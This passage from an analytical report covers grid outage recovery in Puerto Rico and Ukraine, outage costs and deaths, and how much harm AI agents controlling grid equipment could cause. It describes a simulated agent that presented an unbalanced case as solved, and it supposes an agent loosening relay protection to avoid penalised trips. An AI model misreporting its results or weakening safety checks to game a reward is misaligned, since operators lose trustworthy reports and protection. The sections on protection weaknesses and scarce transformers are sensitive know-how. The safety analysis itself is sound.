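| Québec's pace, with the crews Puerto Rico actually had | 15 to 19 weeks |
| What happened | 27 weeks |

On these figures, the slow arrival of crews added about two or three months. Missing parts, mountains and poor organisation probably account for most of the remaining two or three months. This split is uncertain because poles are a crude measure of work and the count for Puerto Rico is a minimum. If Puerto Rico lost 100,000 poles, the same crews would have needed about 22 to 32 weeks at Québec's pace, so the physical damage and the crew numbers could explain most or all of the 27 weeks.

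The model therefore gets the order of magnitude right for Puerto Rico but underestimates the time when it uses the minimum count of poles. Besides the count, a likely reason is that it treats crews and ordinary parts as separate, although a crew without poles gets little done. It also does not cover the last 5% of customers, whose reconnection took another 20 weeks because each needed so much work.

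The second term mattered less than the damage might suggest. Some of Puerto Rico's substations needed complete rebuilding, and restoration of its 56 transmission substations had made no progress between December and February. But a PREPA adviser told Ferris that the grid had enough connections to carry power around the destroyed substations, though less reliably. A destroyed substation has a long P only if the power has no other route. The temporary line in Québec had a similar effect. Without it, part of Montréal's supply might have depended on a line that took months to build, no matter how many crews were working elsewhere.

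### Ukraine in the winter of 2025–26

In Ukraine the damage kept coming while crews were repairing it. The backlog of broken capacity, B, changes at the rate

dB/dt = A − R

where A is the capacity damaged each month and R is the capacity repaired. As long as A is larger than R, there is no finishing date to calculate.

Artem Nekrasov, then Ukraine's acting energy minister, said in December 2025 that attacks had damaged 8 GW of generation in the three autumn months and that workers had restored about half, according to the Ukrainian news site dev.ua's *If the strikes stopped now, it would take two months*. Attacks therefore damaged about 2.7 GW a month, while workers repaired about 1.3 GW. At that pace, repairing the remaining 4 GW would take three months if the attacks stopped. Nekrasov estimated that the grid could run without disconnecting customers after two months, which is compatible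 because a grid can meet demand before every power station is repaired. The attacks continued, so neither estimate could be tested.

The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) reported on 5 March that attacks since October had damaged more than 9 GW of capacity and that 3.5 GW was partly working again. Combining these figures with the pre-winter forecast in the International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) gives a rough balance for early March.

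| Item | GW |
|---|---|
| Generation expected before the winter | 17.6 |
| Damaged since October | −9 |
| Partly restored | +3.5 |
| New small generators | +0.9 |
| Maximum imports | +2.45 |
| Total | About 15.5 |
| Winter peak demand | 16.5 to 18 |

Ukraine would have had about half the power it needed at peak demand without repairs, imports and new generators, which reduced the shortfall to perhaps 1 to 2.5 GW. The true shortfall was probably larger in midwinter, when fewer repairs were complete, and partly restored units may not reach full output. It also varied by region, because attacks on the network made it harder to move power from west to east.

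Imports covered about 20% of consumption during the winter, according to OSW. In February they averaged nearly 1.9 GW, about three-quarters of the maximum. Operators managed the remaining shortage by disconnecting districts in turn. In November 2025, scheduled cuts already lasted up to 12 hours a day in some regions, and some winter outages lasted more than 24 hours.

Stockpiles and second-hand equipment kept repairs going, but supplies of both were shrinking. Ukraine's equipment hubs sent 3,336 tonnes of equipment to energy companies while foreign partners delivered 1,713 tonnes. The average shipment from the hubs weighed about eight tonnes, so most must have held items much smaller than a large transformer.

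The Kyiv Independent's *Destroy. Fix. Repeat* (2025) reports that the grid operator, Ukrenergo, had used up nearly all the suitable second-hand equipment it could find. Parts of its grid run at 750,000 volts, which few other countries use. DTEK, a private power company, had to turn down two Swiss transformers worth $10 million each because they did not fit. Ukrenergo's head said that making new equipment took up to three months for lower voltages and up to a year for 750,000 volts. These times are well below the average American wait for a large transformer, perhaps because they exclude the wait for a factory slot.

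Transformer losses were also far above any normal rate. dev.ua reports that 60 were destroyed in about a month in late 2025, but doesn't give their sizes. A healthy fleet of 500 large transformers that lost 1% a year would take 12 years to lose that many.

From mid-March 2026, milder weather allowed some days without any restrictions on households, which repairs alone had not achieved. About 5.5 GW was still out of service. OSW reports that Darnytska, one of Kyiv's big heat and power plants, was completely destroyed, and doubts whether Ukraine could rebuild it before the next winter. Constant switching on and off had also worn out equipment that had not been hit in attacks.

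Patching is much faster than rebuilding. Ukraine's available capacity rose from 12 GW after the attacks of spring 2024 to an expected 17.6 GW in October 2025, or about 0.3 GW a month, including new plants. That is a quarter of the repair rate in autumn 2025, when crews were presumably fixing the easiest damage first. The government's plan to restore 4 GW before the winter of 2026–27 would have needed nearly twice the 2024–25 pace. New attacks can also undo repairs. The Trypilska power station, destroyed in spring 2024, had only recently been rebuilt when drones severely damaged it in September 2025.

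### What carries over to a control error

A control error would break particular machines and leave the poles and wires standing, so the repair labor (W) would be small, but the wait for parts (P) could be very long. Suppose an AI agent's wrong setting wrecks ten generator step-up transformers, and replacing each one takes 20 people six weeks. The work would total 1,200 worker-weeks, or 12 weeks for a team of 100. Without spares, the wait for new transformers would be about 144 weeks at 2025 lead times, and adding the thousands of lineworkers that Puerto Rico lacked would make almost no difference. Spares would cut the outage of those power stations from nearly three years to about three months.

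Puerto Rico's eleven-month recovery is a poor guide to recovery from a control error, because roads would be open, phones would probably work, and repair crews would not be living in damaged homes. Ukraine is a closer comparison because it lost so many large machines, though its losses continued for months. After a control error, the losses should stop once someone finds the cause and takes away the agent's access. If nobody finds the cause, replacement machines could fail in the same way, as Trypilska's did under attack.

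Puerto Rico's power stations restarted within weeks, but a home at the end of a broken line had no grid power until a crew reached it. Where the lines still work, operators can share out whatever the surviving power stations produce among customers, and 12 hours of electricity a day is far better than none for months. Neighbouring grids can send more, as they did to Ukraine, unless they rely on the same faulty software and have lost machines of their own.

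## How cost and deaths grow with the length of an outage

Operators who ration power need to know whether one long outage does more harm than several short ones. An outage's cost per hour is usually highest in the first minutes and then falls for at least the first day. It may rise again after two or three weeks, but the evidence is limited.

### Two ways to price an outage

The value of lost load is the cost of an outage divided by the electricity that customers would have used:

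VoLL = C / (P × t)

If an outage lasts t hours and costs customers C dollars, and they would have drawn P kilowatts, the cost per kilowatt-hour not supplied is C/(Pt). This is usually far above the retail price of electricity, because a business uses a little electricity to produce something worth much more.

Planning tools often treat the value of lost load as a single number, although it changes with the length of the outage, according to *Designing resilient decentralized energy systems*. A customer damage function avoids this problem by giving the total cost C(t) for each length t. The American energy laboratory NREL, in *New Customer Damage Function Calculator Estimates Costs of an Electric Grid Outage*, divides the cost into three parts:

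C(t) = F + S(t) + c × t

F is the fixed cost of losing power at all, such as lost data or a ruined batch. S(t) is the value of the goods that have spoiled by time t, and c is the cost of each further hour, such as lost sales.

Suppose a restaurant has a fixed cost of $500 per outage, loses $100 an hour in sales and has $3,000 of food that spoils after six hours. Its average cost is $600 an hour for a one-hour outage and $200 an hour for a five-hour one. Spoiled food raises the average to about $540 an hour for an eight-hour outage, but it falls to about $250 an hour over a full day. *Power Outages Cost More Than We Account For*, from the American energy research group RMI, puts the critical window for temperature-sensitive goods at four to eight hours.

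In a long outage, c can change too. It falls if the restaurant rents a generator, and it rises if fuel runs out, staff leave or the owner can no longer pay the rent.

### What outages cost American customers

The best American figures come from *ICE Calculator 2* (2026), in which the US national laboratory Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Resource Innovations describe the latest version of their interruption cost calculator. They ran 15 surveys between December 2022 and June 2025 and kept valid answers from 4,156 households and 5,287 businesses and other organisations.

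Much of a household's loss is inconvenience, so the researchers asked what people would pay for a hypothetical backup service. They might offer it for $5, then ask anyone who accepted whether they would pay $10. Organisations estimated their lost production and extra costs, minus savings such as unused fuel.

The last two columns below divide the increase in cost since the previous row by the extra hours.

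| Length of outage | Household | Organisation | Household, per extra hour | Organisation, per extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | $1.83 | $548 | $22 | $6,600 |
| 2 hours | $10.91 | $3,571 | $4.70 | $1,600 |
| 8 hours | $26.62 | $7,708 | $2.60 | $690 |
| 24 hours | $56.66 | $13,878 | $1.90 | $390 |

Interpolating between these points gives about $7 for a household and $2,400 for an organisation after one hour, and $43 and $11,000 after 16 hours. Costs vary widely around these averages. A day without power costs $1,460 for an organisation at the 5th percentile of electricity use and $41,525 for one at the 95th.

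The steady decline in cost per hour in the table comes partly from the smooth curves the researchers fitted to the households' answers. The answers themselves averaged $7.66 for two hours and $31.72 for eight, so the cost per hour rose slightly over that period, perhaps because food starts to spoil. The estimate for a full day may also be too low, because more than a quarter of households agreed to pay $120, the highest price offered for a 24-hour outage, and some might have paid much more.

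On these figures, rotating outages among customers is expensive. Four two-hour cuts would cost an average organisation about $14,300, nearly twice as much as one eight-hour cut. An AI agent that rationed power using a single value of lost load would treat the two plans as equal. Rotation can still be the better choice, because short cuts keep homes warm and food cold, and the survey found that advance warning lowers an organisation's costs.

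The researchers did not design the surveys for outages longer than 24 hours, or ask how costs would change if a whole region lost power. Berkeley Lab nevertheless said of an earlier version of the calculator that a 24-hour outage across Texas could cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure applies the calculator beyond local outages. The survey data on large users are also weak, because only 35 of the very largest responded, against a target of 483.

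### Methods for outages of days or weeks

Researchers can ask customers about longer outages, but few people have lived through one. For *Estimates of the Economic Impacts of Long-Duration, Widespread Power Disruptions*, Baik, LaCommare and colleagues (2025) surveyed customers in Puerto Rico, where many people have experienced long outages. They estimate that an outage across the whole territory would cost customers $1 billion after one day, $5 billion after 14 days and $29 billion after 30 days. These totals exclude deaths, repairs to the grid and losses to businesses that still have power.

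Input-output models add some of those indirect losses. They use a table of what each industry buys from the others:

x = (I − A)⁻¹ × f

The matrix A gives how much each industry needs from every other industry per dollar of output, I is the identity matrix, f is what final customers buy, and x is the output needed to supply it. When f falls for one industry, its suppliers produce less, and so do their suppliers. The proportions in A are fixed, so a firm in the model cannot switch suppliers or make up lost output later.

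General equilibrium models simulate how firms and households respond to shortages and prices. Larsen, Carvallo and colleagues (2024), in *Power Outage Economics Tool*, combined such a model with a survey of a utility's customers in and around Chicago. They estimate that an outage across the utility's whole service area would reduce the area's GDP by $2.2 billion if it lasted one day, $4.3 billion if it lasted three days and $17.1 billion if it lasted 14 days. These losses are 1.3%, 2.6% and 10.4% of the area's GDP over three months.

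The methods give different results partly because they start from different quantities. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods* (Sprintson and Oughton, 2026) estimates the loss from the 2021 Texas blackouts at $3.24 billion, averaged over several input-output models and ways of measuring the shock. Its figure of 3.97 billion kWh of lost electricity implies a loss of about $0.82 per kWh. The interruption cost calculator gives $2.18 per kWh for households and $31 for organisations in a 24-hour outage. The gap is largely because the paper starts from the value of the electricity that customers did not buy, whereas the calculator starts from the activities that the outage prevented.

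Input-output estimates also vary a lot. Sprintson and Oughton found that a result could change by as much as 52.8% of the average depending on whether it was based on household counts, kWh or satellite measurements of night-time light. They also cite research in which a different assumption about inventories doubled the estimated loss.

Surveys and economic models also differ on lost sales. If a shop without power loses a customer to a competitor across town, the shop reports a loss in a survey, but the regional economy loses little. When a blackout covers the whole region, there may be no open competitor, so the regional economy is more likely to lose the sale too.

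### How adaptation and failing services change the cost

Customers adapt more as an outage gets longer. In the Chicago survey, 33% of households said they would move out temporarily during a one-day outage and 83% during a 14-day one. Among large businesses, the share that would simply shut down fell from 54% to 31%, while the share that would rent a generator rose from 10% to 26%.

More than 70% of the modelled cost of a two-week outage comes from coping measures, according to the USC Price School, the public policy school of two of the study's co-authors. This may explain the model's odd result that the loss of GDP after 14 days is twice the loss of business revenue. A business that rents a generator adds to the rental company's revenue but becomes less productive itself. Larsen and colleagues still found that doubling backup generation would avoid 11 to 14% of the GDP loss, even after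 paying for the equipment.

Poorer households have fewer ways to adapt. In the Chicago model, high-income households lost the largest share of their consumption in a one-day outage, but low-income households lost the largest share in a 14-day outage. Larsen and colleagues suggest that richer people can leave and spend their money elsewhere.

Adaptation also fails if the services it depends on stop. A generator needs fuel deliveries, a hotel needs water and a shop needs a way to take payments. In Puerto Rico, 56 of the 64 large businesses and public bodies in the survey had generators. Yet large businesses expected to lose an average of $62,000 in revenue in a one-day outage and $1.6 million in a 14-day one, about 26 times as much for an outage 14 times as long.

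In that comparison, however, the longer outages also covered larger areas. Baik and colleagues described the one-day outage as affecting one neighbourhood, the 14-day outage a region and the 30-day outage the whole territory. Some of the extra loss therefore comes from having no working suppliers or customers nearby, not from the extra days.

### Estimates for real blackouts

The 2003 Northeast blackout cost $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the National Academies, or $80 to $200 for each of the 50 million people affected. An input-output study cited by Sprintson and Oughton estimated a loss of up to $6.53 billion over three days, including $2.12 billion directly from the lost power.

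The interruption cost calculator can be roughly checked against the 2003 range. Fifty million people make up about 20 million households, and the calculator's survey population had about one organisation for every 11 households. On that basis, the calculator gives a cost of about $15 billion for an eight-hour outage and about $26 billion for a 24-hour one. Prices have risen by roughly 75% since 2003, so the National Academies' range is about $7 billion to $18 billion in 2025 money. The eight-hour figure falls within that range, which is reasonable because most areas had power again within hours. The 24-hour figure is above it, so the calculator may overestimate the cost of a full day across a region, or the 2003 estimates may have missed some losses.

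Loss estimates for Texas in 2021 vary too widely to show much about the cost of the outage itself. The USC Price School reports losses as high as $130 billion, 40 times Sprintson and Oughton's average. That figure probably includes burst pipes and other damage from the cold, which the lower estimate mostly leaves out. Some of this damage would have happened even with the power on.

Early estimates for the Iberian blackout of 2025 were smaller. Spain's employers' federation, CEOE, put the loss at about €1.6 billion, and analysts at the bank RBC estimated €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion. The top of that range is about €75 per person in Spain and Portugal. A low figure is plausible because most customers had power again by the next morning and factories could make up some lost production.

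Scenario studies give much larger estimates. *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical attack that damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million Americans without power. It estimates the cost to the economy at $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in an extreme version with 100 damaged generators and a longer outage. These totals depend on the assumptions about damage and repair times, so they are not evidence that such an outage is likely or that doubling the damage would quadruple real costs.

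### Whether cost grows faster than duration

If an outage's cost grew faster than its length, doubling the length would more than double the cost. The table compares the growth of the two.

| Estimate | Growth in length | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|
| American customers, 2 to 24 hours | 12 times | 5 times for households, 4 times for organisations |
| Chicago area, 1 to 14 days | 14 times | 8 times |
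| Puerto Rico, 1 to 14 days | 14 times | 5 times |
| Puerto Rico, 14 to 30 days | 2.1 times | 6 times |

For most of the first two weeks, the evidence suggests that cost grows more slowly than duration. The main exceptions are the hours when food spoils and the times when a particular plant is damaged, such as when the metal in a smelter solidifies. The decline in cost per day is much less clear after the first day. In the Chicago model, the cost of each extra day rises from about $1.05 billion between the first and third days to $1.16 billion between the third and fourteenth.

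Only the Puerto Rico survey provides evidence that costs grow faster after two weeks, and this result depends heavily on the fitted curve. For large businesses and public bodies, which account for most of the total, the curve gives roughly $104,000 each after 14 days and $745,000 after 30, while their median answers were $180,000 and $520,000. Multiplying each customer group's median answers by its number of customers gives a total of about $7 billion after 14 days and $21 billion after 30, a threefold increase compared with the curve's sixfold increase.

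Even the threefold increase is doubtful. With the large customers' mean answers instead of their medians, the average cost per day is almost the same for both outage lengths, at about $86,000. The 30-day outage also covers a larger area, which may explain part of the increase. The survey had no answers from Puerto Rico's drug manufacturers.

Even so, some costs probably accelerate after a few weeks, because savings run out and customers switch permanently to other suppliers. But there is no good estimate of how fast this happens, and hardly any evidence on outages of several months.

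### Counting deaths

Officials can judge case by case whether the disaster caused each death, or they can estimate excess deaths, the number above what is expected for that time of year. Case-by-case counts tend to miss people such as a heart patient who dies at home after the air conditioning stops. Excess-death estimates include these people, but they also include deaths from the storm or the cold itself.

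The two methods can give very different death counts even for a short outage. The National Academies attribute 11 deaths to the 2003 blackout. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) compared daily death records and estimated about 90 excess deaths in New York City alone.

After Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico's government at first counted 64 deaths. Santos-Lozada and Howard (2018) used official death records to estimate 1,139 excess deaths by the end of 2017. Researchers at George Washington University extended the period to February 2018, allowed for the many people who had left the island, and estimated 2,975 excess deaths (range 2,658 to 3,290). The government adopted that estimate as the official toll.

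Kishore and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,299 households and produced a higher, often-quoted estimate of 4,645 deaths. Because few deaths occurred in the sample, their range is wide, from 793 to 8,498, and is compatible with both of the other estimates. The survey is more useful for understanding the causes of death. Families attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care. Nearly a tenth of households had trouble with breathing equipment that needed electricity, and more had trouble getting medicines.

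Texas's health department counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021. It attributed 161 to exposure to cold, 25 to existing illnesses that the storm made worse and 19 to carbon monoxide, which can build up when people run generators or burn charcoal indoors. Most of the others died in road accidents, fires and falls. BuzzFeed News estimated 702 excess deaths in the worst week, with a range of 426 to 978.

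Dividing these estimates by person-days without power gives a crude test of whether deaths grow faster than the length of the outage. The Texas row uses a University of Houston survey in which 69% of people lost power, for an average of 42 hours. The Puerto Rico row uses the average wait of 84 days.

| Event | Estimated deaths | Person-days without power | Deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
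| New York City, 2003 | 90 | 8 million | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | 246 to 702 | 31 million | 8 to 22 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 1,139 to 4,645 | 280 million | 4 to 17 |

The death rate was no higher in Puerto Rico's long outage than in the two short ones. This is consistent with deaths growing roughly in proportion to an outage's duration, at a rate affected by the weather and people's health. Three events are too few to establish this, especially since the storms themselves caused some of the deaths in Texas and Puerto Rico.

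Who dies can also change as an outage goes on, even if the average stays steady. Someone on an oxygen machine may have only hours of battery power, and a badly heated home can become dangerous overnight. Missed dialysis becomes life-threatening within days, while a lack of medicines or regular care can kill over weeks or months. In the American cost survey, 23% of households had a member with a serious medical condition that an outage could make worse. Finding these people and bringing them batteries, or moving them somewhere with power, could save lives long before the grid is repaired.

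## What limits the harm from an AI agent's mistaken commands

An AI agent's mistake on an electricity grid would most likely cause an outage lasting hours. For an outage to last months, the mistake would have to get past the protection at many sites and break more machines than there are spares to replace them. The worst case therefore depends more on what a utility lets the agent control than on how often the agent is wrong.

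### What AI does on the grid in late 2026

The best-documented uses of AI on the grid are advisory. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is working with Google on forecasting, according to Utility Dive. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, and the utility Duke Energy use AI to speed up the process of connecting new power plants, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*.

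None of these uses operates equipment, but bad advice can still do harm. A demand forecast that is too low can leave too few power stations running, and a poor maintenance ranking can leave a failing part in service, as happened at North Hyde, where no AI was involved.

AI is also moving closer to use in control rooms. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. That support could range from summarising alarms to recommending which line to switch. In *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), Mark Robens of Siemens Energy says that AI in power stations depends on trusted control and connected operating data. His company sells control systems, so it has an interest in that view.

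It is unclear how much live equipment AI agents already control. In September 2026, New York's regulator ordered utilities to list their uses of AI, which suggests that even regulators don't know the full extent. Pendleton and colleagues write that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid, but "managing" could mean forecasting rather than controlling equipment. Wilden reports that uneven results and results that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. This inability would also slow recovery from a mistake.

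Governors and synchronizers have long acted without human approval, but they follow fixed rules. An AI agent can put together a sequence of actions that nobody programmed (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, 2026). Engineers therefore can't test every sequence beforehand.

### Tests on simulated grids

Researchers have tested agents built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on simulated power grids. The tests measured how often the models fail at particular tasks, but not how often an agent operating a real grid would cause an outage.

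*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, connected six language models to conventional grid software. The models chose which calculations to run, and the software did the arithmetic. All six found the cheapest way to run the generators on a standard test grid with 118 connection points. When asked which five lines would be most dangerous to lose, five models gave the same list. The sixth model's list differed by one line, and it reported a worst overload of 165% instead of 137%.

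The question about lines had no reference answer, so the five models' agreement does not prove that they were right. In one published example, the agent reported 3,868 MW of generation for 4,242 MW of demand, which cannot balance. It noted the gap and suggested checking the data, but still presented the case as solved.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a harder search problem. A simulated grid had 46 lines and transformers, which makes 1,035 possible pairs that could fail together. The agent could check 80 pairs and had to find the 20 worst. Averaged over eight versions of the grid, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 30% of them, while three smaller models found between 1% and 8%. A simple script that ranked pairs by load and checked the most heavily loaded ones found 52%. The agents had a tool that gave them the same ranking, so GPT-5.5 would have done better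 by following it.

None of the language models tried to make the grid safer by changing the generators' output, although they had a tool for this. Failing to act can matter as much as giving a wrong command, as it did in Ohio in 2003. The simulation also did not model voltage, so it could not have shown a collapse like Spain's.

Agents did better on narrower tasks. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) gave three of Anthropic's models a faulty simulation of a solar plant and let them change four control settings, with up to five attempts. Two models repaired it in all ten runs and the third in nine. In another task, agents had to pick the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and test possible remedies. Five commercial models succeeded in 70 to 100% of runs. A small open model failed every time, mainly because it could not operate the software.

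Ten runs are too few to establish that an agent is safe. A model that fails 26% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all ten. Newer models may do better on all these tests, but utilities would need far longer trials to measure rare failures. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) notes that the field has no settled way to evaluate such agents.

### What happens when the simulated commands take effect

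The most relevant experiment, in *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026), let AI continuously control equipment in a simulated rural power network with batteries, wind farms and solar plants. One small AI model forecast demand and renewable output, another estimated the voltages, and a small language model set the batteries and limited wind and solar output every 15 minutes.

Without any inserted errors, the language model proposed an unsafe action in 0.02% of steps, or about once in 52 days of operation. When the researchers deliberately inserted errors, such as a value in the wrong unit, about 90% did not lead to a wrong action, but about 38 wrong actions still took effect in each 16-day run. The worst raised the voltage to 6.7% above its nominal level, which exceeds the 5% limit but is unlikely to break anything.

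No wrong action took effect when the researchers used a separate program to check the agent's commands against the physics of the network. A simpler check, an ordinary power-flow calculation, also stopped every wrong action. A filter that adjusted every command to stay within the network's limits did too, but it cut about 50% more wind and solar output than the researchers' program.

The check missed many mistakes made earlier in the chain. For example, it flagged only 27% of the forecaster's natural errors about demand. Checking the final command therefore seems more important than catching every mistake that leads to it. But the experiment's sensors were accurate apart from ordinary noise and gaps, so it did not test what happens when a false reading misleads both the controller and the check, as in the Merrimack Valley.

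### Five factors that set the ceiling

The ceiling is the most harm that one mistake could do, however unlikely that mistake is. It depends on five factors.

| Factor | Lower ceiling | Higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Commands within reach | Generator output within fixed limits | Relay settings, cooling settings or dam gates |
| Protection independent of the agent | Separate sensors, and settings the agent cannot change | A limit device that uses the agent's own sensor |
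| Sites acting on the same error | One substation | Hundreds of sites with the same model or setting |
| Scarcity of what could break | Parts in a nearby warehouse | Large transformers without spares |
| Recovery capacity | Other routes for the power and enough crews | A single route, or crews needed everywhere at once |

The first three factors determine roughly how many machines break:

B = N × a × f

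N is the number of sites that receive the same mistake. The variable a is the share of those sites where the agent can send a command or setting that could break something, and f is the share of these where protection fails to prevent the damage.

Suppose a mistake reaches 400 sites and the agent can send a dangerous setting to 100 of them. Two machines break if protection fails at 2% of those 100 sites, but 50 break if it fails at half of them because the mistake also weakened the protection. With ten suitable spares, both machines in the first case could be replaced within weeks, while 40 sites in the second would have to wait for a factory to build replacements.

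Because the factors multiply, reducing any one to zero prevents the damage. An agent that cannot change relay or cooling settings cannot break machines that way, even if it runs at every utility in the country. Closing a breaker out of phase can also wreck a generator, but a synchronism-check relay with its own sensors can block that command.

The formula leaves out harm that occurs without equipment damage. A gas network that loses pressure can take weeks to relight, and water from a gate opened by mistake can kill people within minutes.

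### A wide outage compared with a long one

Suppose one mistake by an agent trips the grid across a large region and cuts power to 10 million customers for 12 hours, while another wrecks equipment and leaves 500,000 customers without power for 60 days.

| Hypothetical outage | Customer-hours lost |
|---|---|
| 10 million customers for 12 hours | 120 million |
| 500,000 customers for 60 days | 720 million |
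| The same 500,000, if they get power for 12 hours a day | 360 million |
| The same 500,000, if the utility reconnects 90% of them after one day | 83 million |

The smaller, 60-day outage causes six times as many lost customer-hours as the larger one, whose total it passes after ten days. The difference in money is probably smaller, because the first hours of an outage are the most expensive. If all the customers were households and the American survey's cost per extra hour stayed the same after the first day, the 60-day outage would cost about four times as much as the larger one. This is a rough guess, because the survey did not cover outages longer than a day.

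The 60-day outage would also be much harder to cause by mistake. About seven substations the size of North Hyde would have to break at once, with no other route for the power they carried. The last row of the table shows that if the utility can reroute power to most customers on the first day, the long outage does less harm than the wide one, even though some customers still wait two months.

Customer-hours also miss some permanent losses from the shorter outage. Twelve hours is long enough to freeze an aluminium smelter.

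### The case for a low ceiling

Engineers designed grid protection to cope with errors and faults, whoever causes them. The evidence that it works for ordinary commands is strong, since the blackouts of 2003 and 2025 caused little reported physical damage.

The evidence is weaker for changes to the protection itself. In both blackouts, most relays tripped early enough or too early, so these events show little about what would happen if an agent had set hundreds of relays to trip too late.

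An attacker can search for the few commands that break machines and send them to the sites with the scarcest equipment. An agent that is not trying to cause damage would find that combination only by accident. If ten agents each independently had a 1% chance of choosing a particular dangerous setting, the chance that all ten would choose it would be one in 10²⁰.

This argument holds for unrelated mistakes but not for a shared one. If all ten sites followed a single agent's choice, the chance would be 1%. Good intentions also don't guarantee safety at a single site. The crews at BC Hydro and in the Merrimack Valley didn't want damage either, but they sent dangerous commands because they had wrong information.

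The record of past blackouts also comes from grids where people made most of the decisions and different utilities made different mistakes, so it is a good guide to the harm from an agent that replaces one operator but a poorer guide if the agent replaces hundreds.

### The case for a higher ceiling

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, warns that shared data, models and software can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure. The review focuses mainly on attacks, but an accidental flaw in a model used by many utilities could spread in the same way. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) suggests that a mistake in a decentralised grid run by AI could cause a widespread blackout. The study explores scenarios, so it does not show how likely this is.

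Using different models might not prevent them from making the same mistake. Five of the six models in GridMind gave identical answers, probably because they all used the same grid software. An error in that software or its data might have made all their answers wrong. But GPT-5.5's results in the search for dangerous pairs varied widely between versions of the same grid. Copies of one model may therefore make different mistakes at different utilities, unless they receive the same faulty update or instruction.

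An AI model that controls equipment at many utilities could plausibly make the same mistake at each of them, and people have already made the same mistakes with relay settings across many utilities. Evidence is missing on how many utilities let the same model control equipment.

An agent can act faster than people can intervene, but today's language models are too slow to steer a cascade. In the short-circuit task, the commercial models took a median of about six to twelve minutes, while a cascade can black out a region in seconds. Speed is a greater concern during normal operation, because an agent could send a wrong setting to a thousand substations before a crew could reach one. It could also reverse the change quickly if someone noticed before anything broke.

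If an AI agent sets too long a delay on a protective relay, the mistake does no harm until a fault occurs, which may be long afterward. The mistake can therefore spread to many sites before anyone sees a consequence.

Ordinary faults would probably reveal a widespread error one site at a time. If an agent had changed 200 relays and each had a 5% chance a year of facing a fault that tested the new setting, the first test would come after about five weeks on average. A utility that investigated that failure properly could correct the other 199 relays. But a severe storm or a regional disturbance could test many of them on the same day.

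If a utility rewards an agent for keeping customers supplied, trips count as failures, and the agent may learn to avoid them by loosening the protection, as staff at Taum Sauk did when they raised the backup probes.

The tests described above don't show whether AI agents would do this. Bahi and Masrur trained their language model to imitate a careful controller, without rewarding it for avoiding trips. In the solar plant task, the software let agents change only four settings. A more direct test would give an agent a simulated grid, a target for reliable supply and permission to change relay settings, then count how often it weakened the protection.

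**Fewer skilled staff.** Pendleton and colleagues forecast that AI will displace labour, but they do not estimate how much this would slow recovery. Losing staff affects the ceiling on harm differently from the other premises. It can lengthen an outage from hours to days if the agent or its remote control system has to be switched off, but it does not make a machine more likely to break once the command has been sent.

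### How much control makes the difference

The maximum harm is probably lower for an agent that can only adjust generators and switch lines within fixed limits. It could still black out a region, and people could die in the outage, but most of the equipment should be fit to restart. The most plausible bad outcome is an outage of hours or a few days.

Greater harm becomes credible if an agent can change protection or cooling settings at hundreds of sites. There is no good estimate of how likely such an agent would be to break many large transformers, and the likelihood would depend on how similar the sites were. Even if many did break, utilities could reroute some power and ration the supply, so this kind of mistake alone seems very unlikely to leave a whole country without any electricity for months.

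Thapa and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's permissions, requiring human approval for some actions and keeping a way to undo changes. Utilities can add separate sensors and limits that the agent cannot change, and try new settings at a few sites before using them everywhere.
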